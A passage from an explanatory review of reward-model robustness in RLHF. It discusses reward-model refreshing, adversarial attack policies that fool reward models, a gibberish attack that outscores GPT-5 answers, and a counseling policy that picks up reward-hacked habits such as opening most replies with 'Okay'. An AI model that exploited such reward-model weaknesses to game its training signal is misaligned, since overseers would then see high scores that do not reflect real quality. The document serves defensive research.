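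In another simulation, the reward model could compute only a weighted sum of the answer's 50 numbers. Moving further in a favored direction always raises a weighted sum, so it has no peak, and no amount of refreshing could teach this reward model the true quality. Ordinary refreshing also collapsed in this simulation.

Given these results, the argument applies more narrowly than its title suggests. Ordinary refreshing can fail when the reward model is too simple or forgets too much, and fixing either problem may be enough without any correction for steering. The results are also consistent with the four-round study, where keeping all the data worked best. The digit networks failed even though they kept all their data, but that may be partly because LeNet was small and had limited capacity.

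The mathematics assumes that the reward model's training loss has a single lowest point and curves upward in every direction, which isn't true of real reward models. The team checked this assumption at 81 points during training in the simulation, and it was false every time. At most of these points, their approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the more exact one, so the method may be useful even where the theory doesn't hold.

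### The test with a language model

Gauthier and colleagues also tested their correction on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. An oracle, a model that stands in for true human preferences, then compared this answer with a reference answer, and the reward model trained on the result.

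The researchers compared ordinary refreshing with two versions of the correction. One used the oracle's judgments when choosing among the eight answers. The other estimated the reward model's errors from its latest update. If the update had lowered an answer's score relative to the reference answer, the method assumed the reward model had been overrating it. These estimates had the right sign about 93% of the time.

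After training, each policy answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another language model compared the answers without knowing which policy had written them:

| Correction compared with ordinary refreshing | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With oracle help | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Without oracle help | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

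The result with oracle help is clear, but a developer could use that version only if they already had a reliable judge for every candidate answer. Without oracle help, the result is weak. The win rate is 52.5%, counting each tie as half a win. The published p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The experiment also used only one random seed.

The test doesn't show whether refreshing the reward model is better or worse than freezing it, because all three policies had a reward model that was repeatedly retrained. The test compares only ways of training the policy alongside that model. It would have needed a fourth policy with a frozen reward model to show whether refreshing caused any harm.

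The team also trained only the final layer of the reward model, which is an unusually tight limit. In their simulations, collapse was most likely in this kind of setting. The oracle's measure of quality was narrow too. The oracle was a frozen copy of the original language model, and it scored each answer by how likely that model was to generate it. The correction with oracle help may therefore have done well partly because it kept the policy close to the original model.

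### Training a policy to fool the reward model

Bukharin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, come closest to the image loop, because they search for failures on purpose. To recognize a failure without asking people, they use two reward models, one as the target and the other as a check. They train an attack policy to find answers that the target scores highly and the check scores very low. As long as the target's score is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the attack policy earns

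$$R_{\text{target}} - \lambda R_{\text{check}},$$

with $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. Answers below the threshold earn less than any above it.

After filtering out weak examples, the team paired each remaining adversarial answer with an ordinary one that the target reward model had scored above average, and labeled the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked again. This procedure is almost the same as the image loop, including the automatic labels, except that each failure is paired with a better answer instead of being put in a reject class.

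The attack was very effective before retraining. In a simulation with a gold reward, it fooled the target on all 128 test prompts, under a strict standard that required the answer's gold reward to be far below normal. An ordinary policy trained for three times as long as was useful met that standard on only 1.3% of prompts. The attack also worked on large published reward models. Human judges agreed that it succeeded in 79% of cases against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and in every case against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. One of these models gave high scores to answers without punctuation, and another to answers that just repeated the prompt.

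After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer succeeded, and the team stopped. This is much better than the digit result, where the same search kept working through fourteen rounds. It is more like the result on photographs, where repeating the original search also did badly.

This result has the same weakness as the photograph result, because the attack that supplied the training examples was also used to decide when to stop. Several of the retrained classifiers described earlier resisted the attack they were trained on but failed against a different one.

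The attack also misses any mistake that the two reward models share. Suppose $\lambda$ = 10 and both models overrate an answer, which the target scores 3 and the other model scores 2.5. The attack policy earns 3 − 25 = −22. If the scores are instead 1 and −2, it earns 1 + 20 = 21, although the target overrates that answer less. Training therefore steers the attack away from shared mistakes, which could remain after any number of rounds. Such mistakes may be common, since the two models in the simulation were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds.

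Retraining worked best with about 1,000 examples, and adding more made the final policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to the attack's answers because they were too similar. On photographs, by contrast, retraining had worked only with an unusually large reject class. Two rounds of attack and retraining also tripled the computing time on Nvidia A100 chips, from 224 hours for ordinary RLHF to 672.

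The best evidence for the method comes from ordinary policies trained against the retrained reward models, because ordinary training searches differently from the attack. These policies stayed better than the original model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional reward model. In the simulation, their highest gold reward was only slightly better, so the main benefit was more stable training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar results with other kinds of adversarial training. Policies trained against the hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and a language model judge preferred their answers.

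### Gibberish that scores better than good answers

An attack policy that starts as a language model mostly writes readable text, so it may never produce the kind of input that resembles a fooling image. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed this limit by passing the policy's output through a fixed random code that swaps almost every token for another before it reaches the reward model. At first, the policy writes ordinary text, which the code turns into gibberish. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy until the gibberish scores well.

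The main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on a standard test of reward models and belongs to the same family as the ready-made reward model used for Rufus-Air. It scored GPT-5's answers 17.5 on average. Random tokens averaged −3.4, and the coded text averaged −18.2 before training. After training, the gibberish averaged 43.8, and all 800 samples beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

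The reward model gives random nonsense low scores, and only a search finds the nonsense it scores highly. The color-image networks that Hein and colleagues trained on plain noise behave similarly.

Zhang and colleagues did not attack a reward model retrained with Bukharin and colleagues' method, and they left training on the gibberish to future work. Their result shows that a search limited to readable text can miss such gibberish, but it doesn't show that the retrained reward models would fail. The result may also matter little for refreshing, because a policy that starts from sensible answers is unlikely to produce this gibberish during normal training.

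### New habits after retraining

Baldo and colleagues tested retraining on habits that a policy had picked up in ordinary use of a reward model. Their policy, a 35-billion-parameter language model, wrote a counselor's next reply in conversations with patients. The reward model had trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' judgments. The team used MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, as a stand-in for true quality.

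When the policy was trained against the reward model alone, its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200, while the reward kept rising. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, but a conversation feels mechanical when most replies open the same way.

In a separate run, a language model checked the policy's replies every five steps for bad habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. It found 20, including long explanations that nobody asked for and questions phrased as a menu of options. Baldo and colleagues used this list to build about 15,000 new comparisons, in which the losing reply showed at least one of the habits and the winning reply showed none. They added these comparisons to the original data and retrained the reward model.

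The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the usual test set (78.61% against 78.48%). When the team trained a new policy against it, the policy's MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The team searched again for bad habits and found 15, which they describe as mostly different from those on the first list.

The digit networks behaved in much the same way, with steady accuracy on ordinary data and new failures after retraining. But over-explaining and questions that offer a choice of answers appear on both the old and new lists of habits, so the new reward model may not have fully learned to penalize them. Other habits are new, such as ending a conversation with a single word like "Night." Most of the original habits made replies longer, so the one-word endings may be an overcorrection.

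The experiment covers only one round, and its labels differ from those in a normal refresh. A language model's list of mistakes, rather than psychologists' comparisons, determined which of the new replies lost, and the winners had to score in the top quarter under the *original* reward model. Any mistake missing from the list could therefore be treated as a mark of quality in the new comparisons. Fresh human judgments might have caught some of these mistakes.

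Baldo and colleagues had more success with correcting the reward during training. Each time the language model developed a new habit, they subtracted 0.5 points from every reply that showed it, and they dropped the penalty once the habit disappeared. With the original reward model, the language model finished at 3.80 on MindEval with the penalties and 3.37 without them. Adding the penalties also gave better results with the retrained reward model. Looking for new failures during training seems to help, as with adversarial training on images, but this method can penalize a habit only after the language model has begun to show it.
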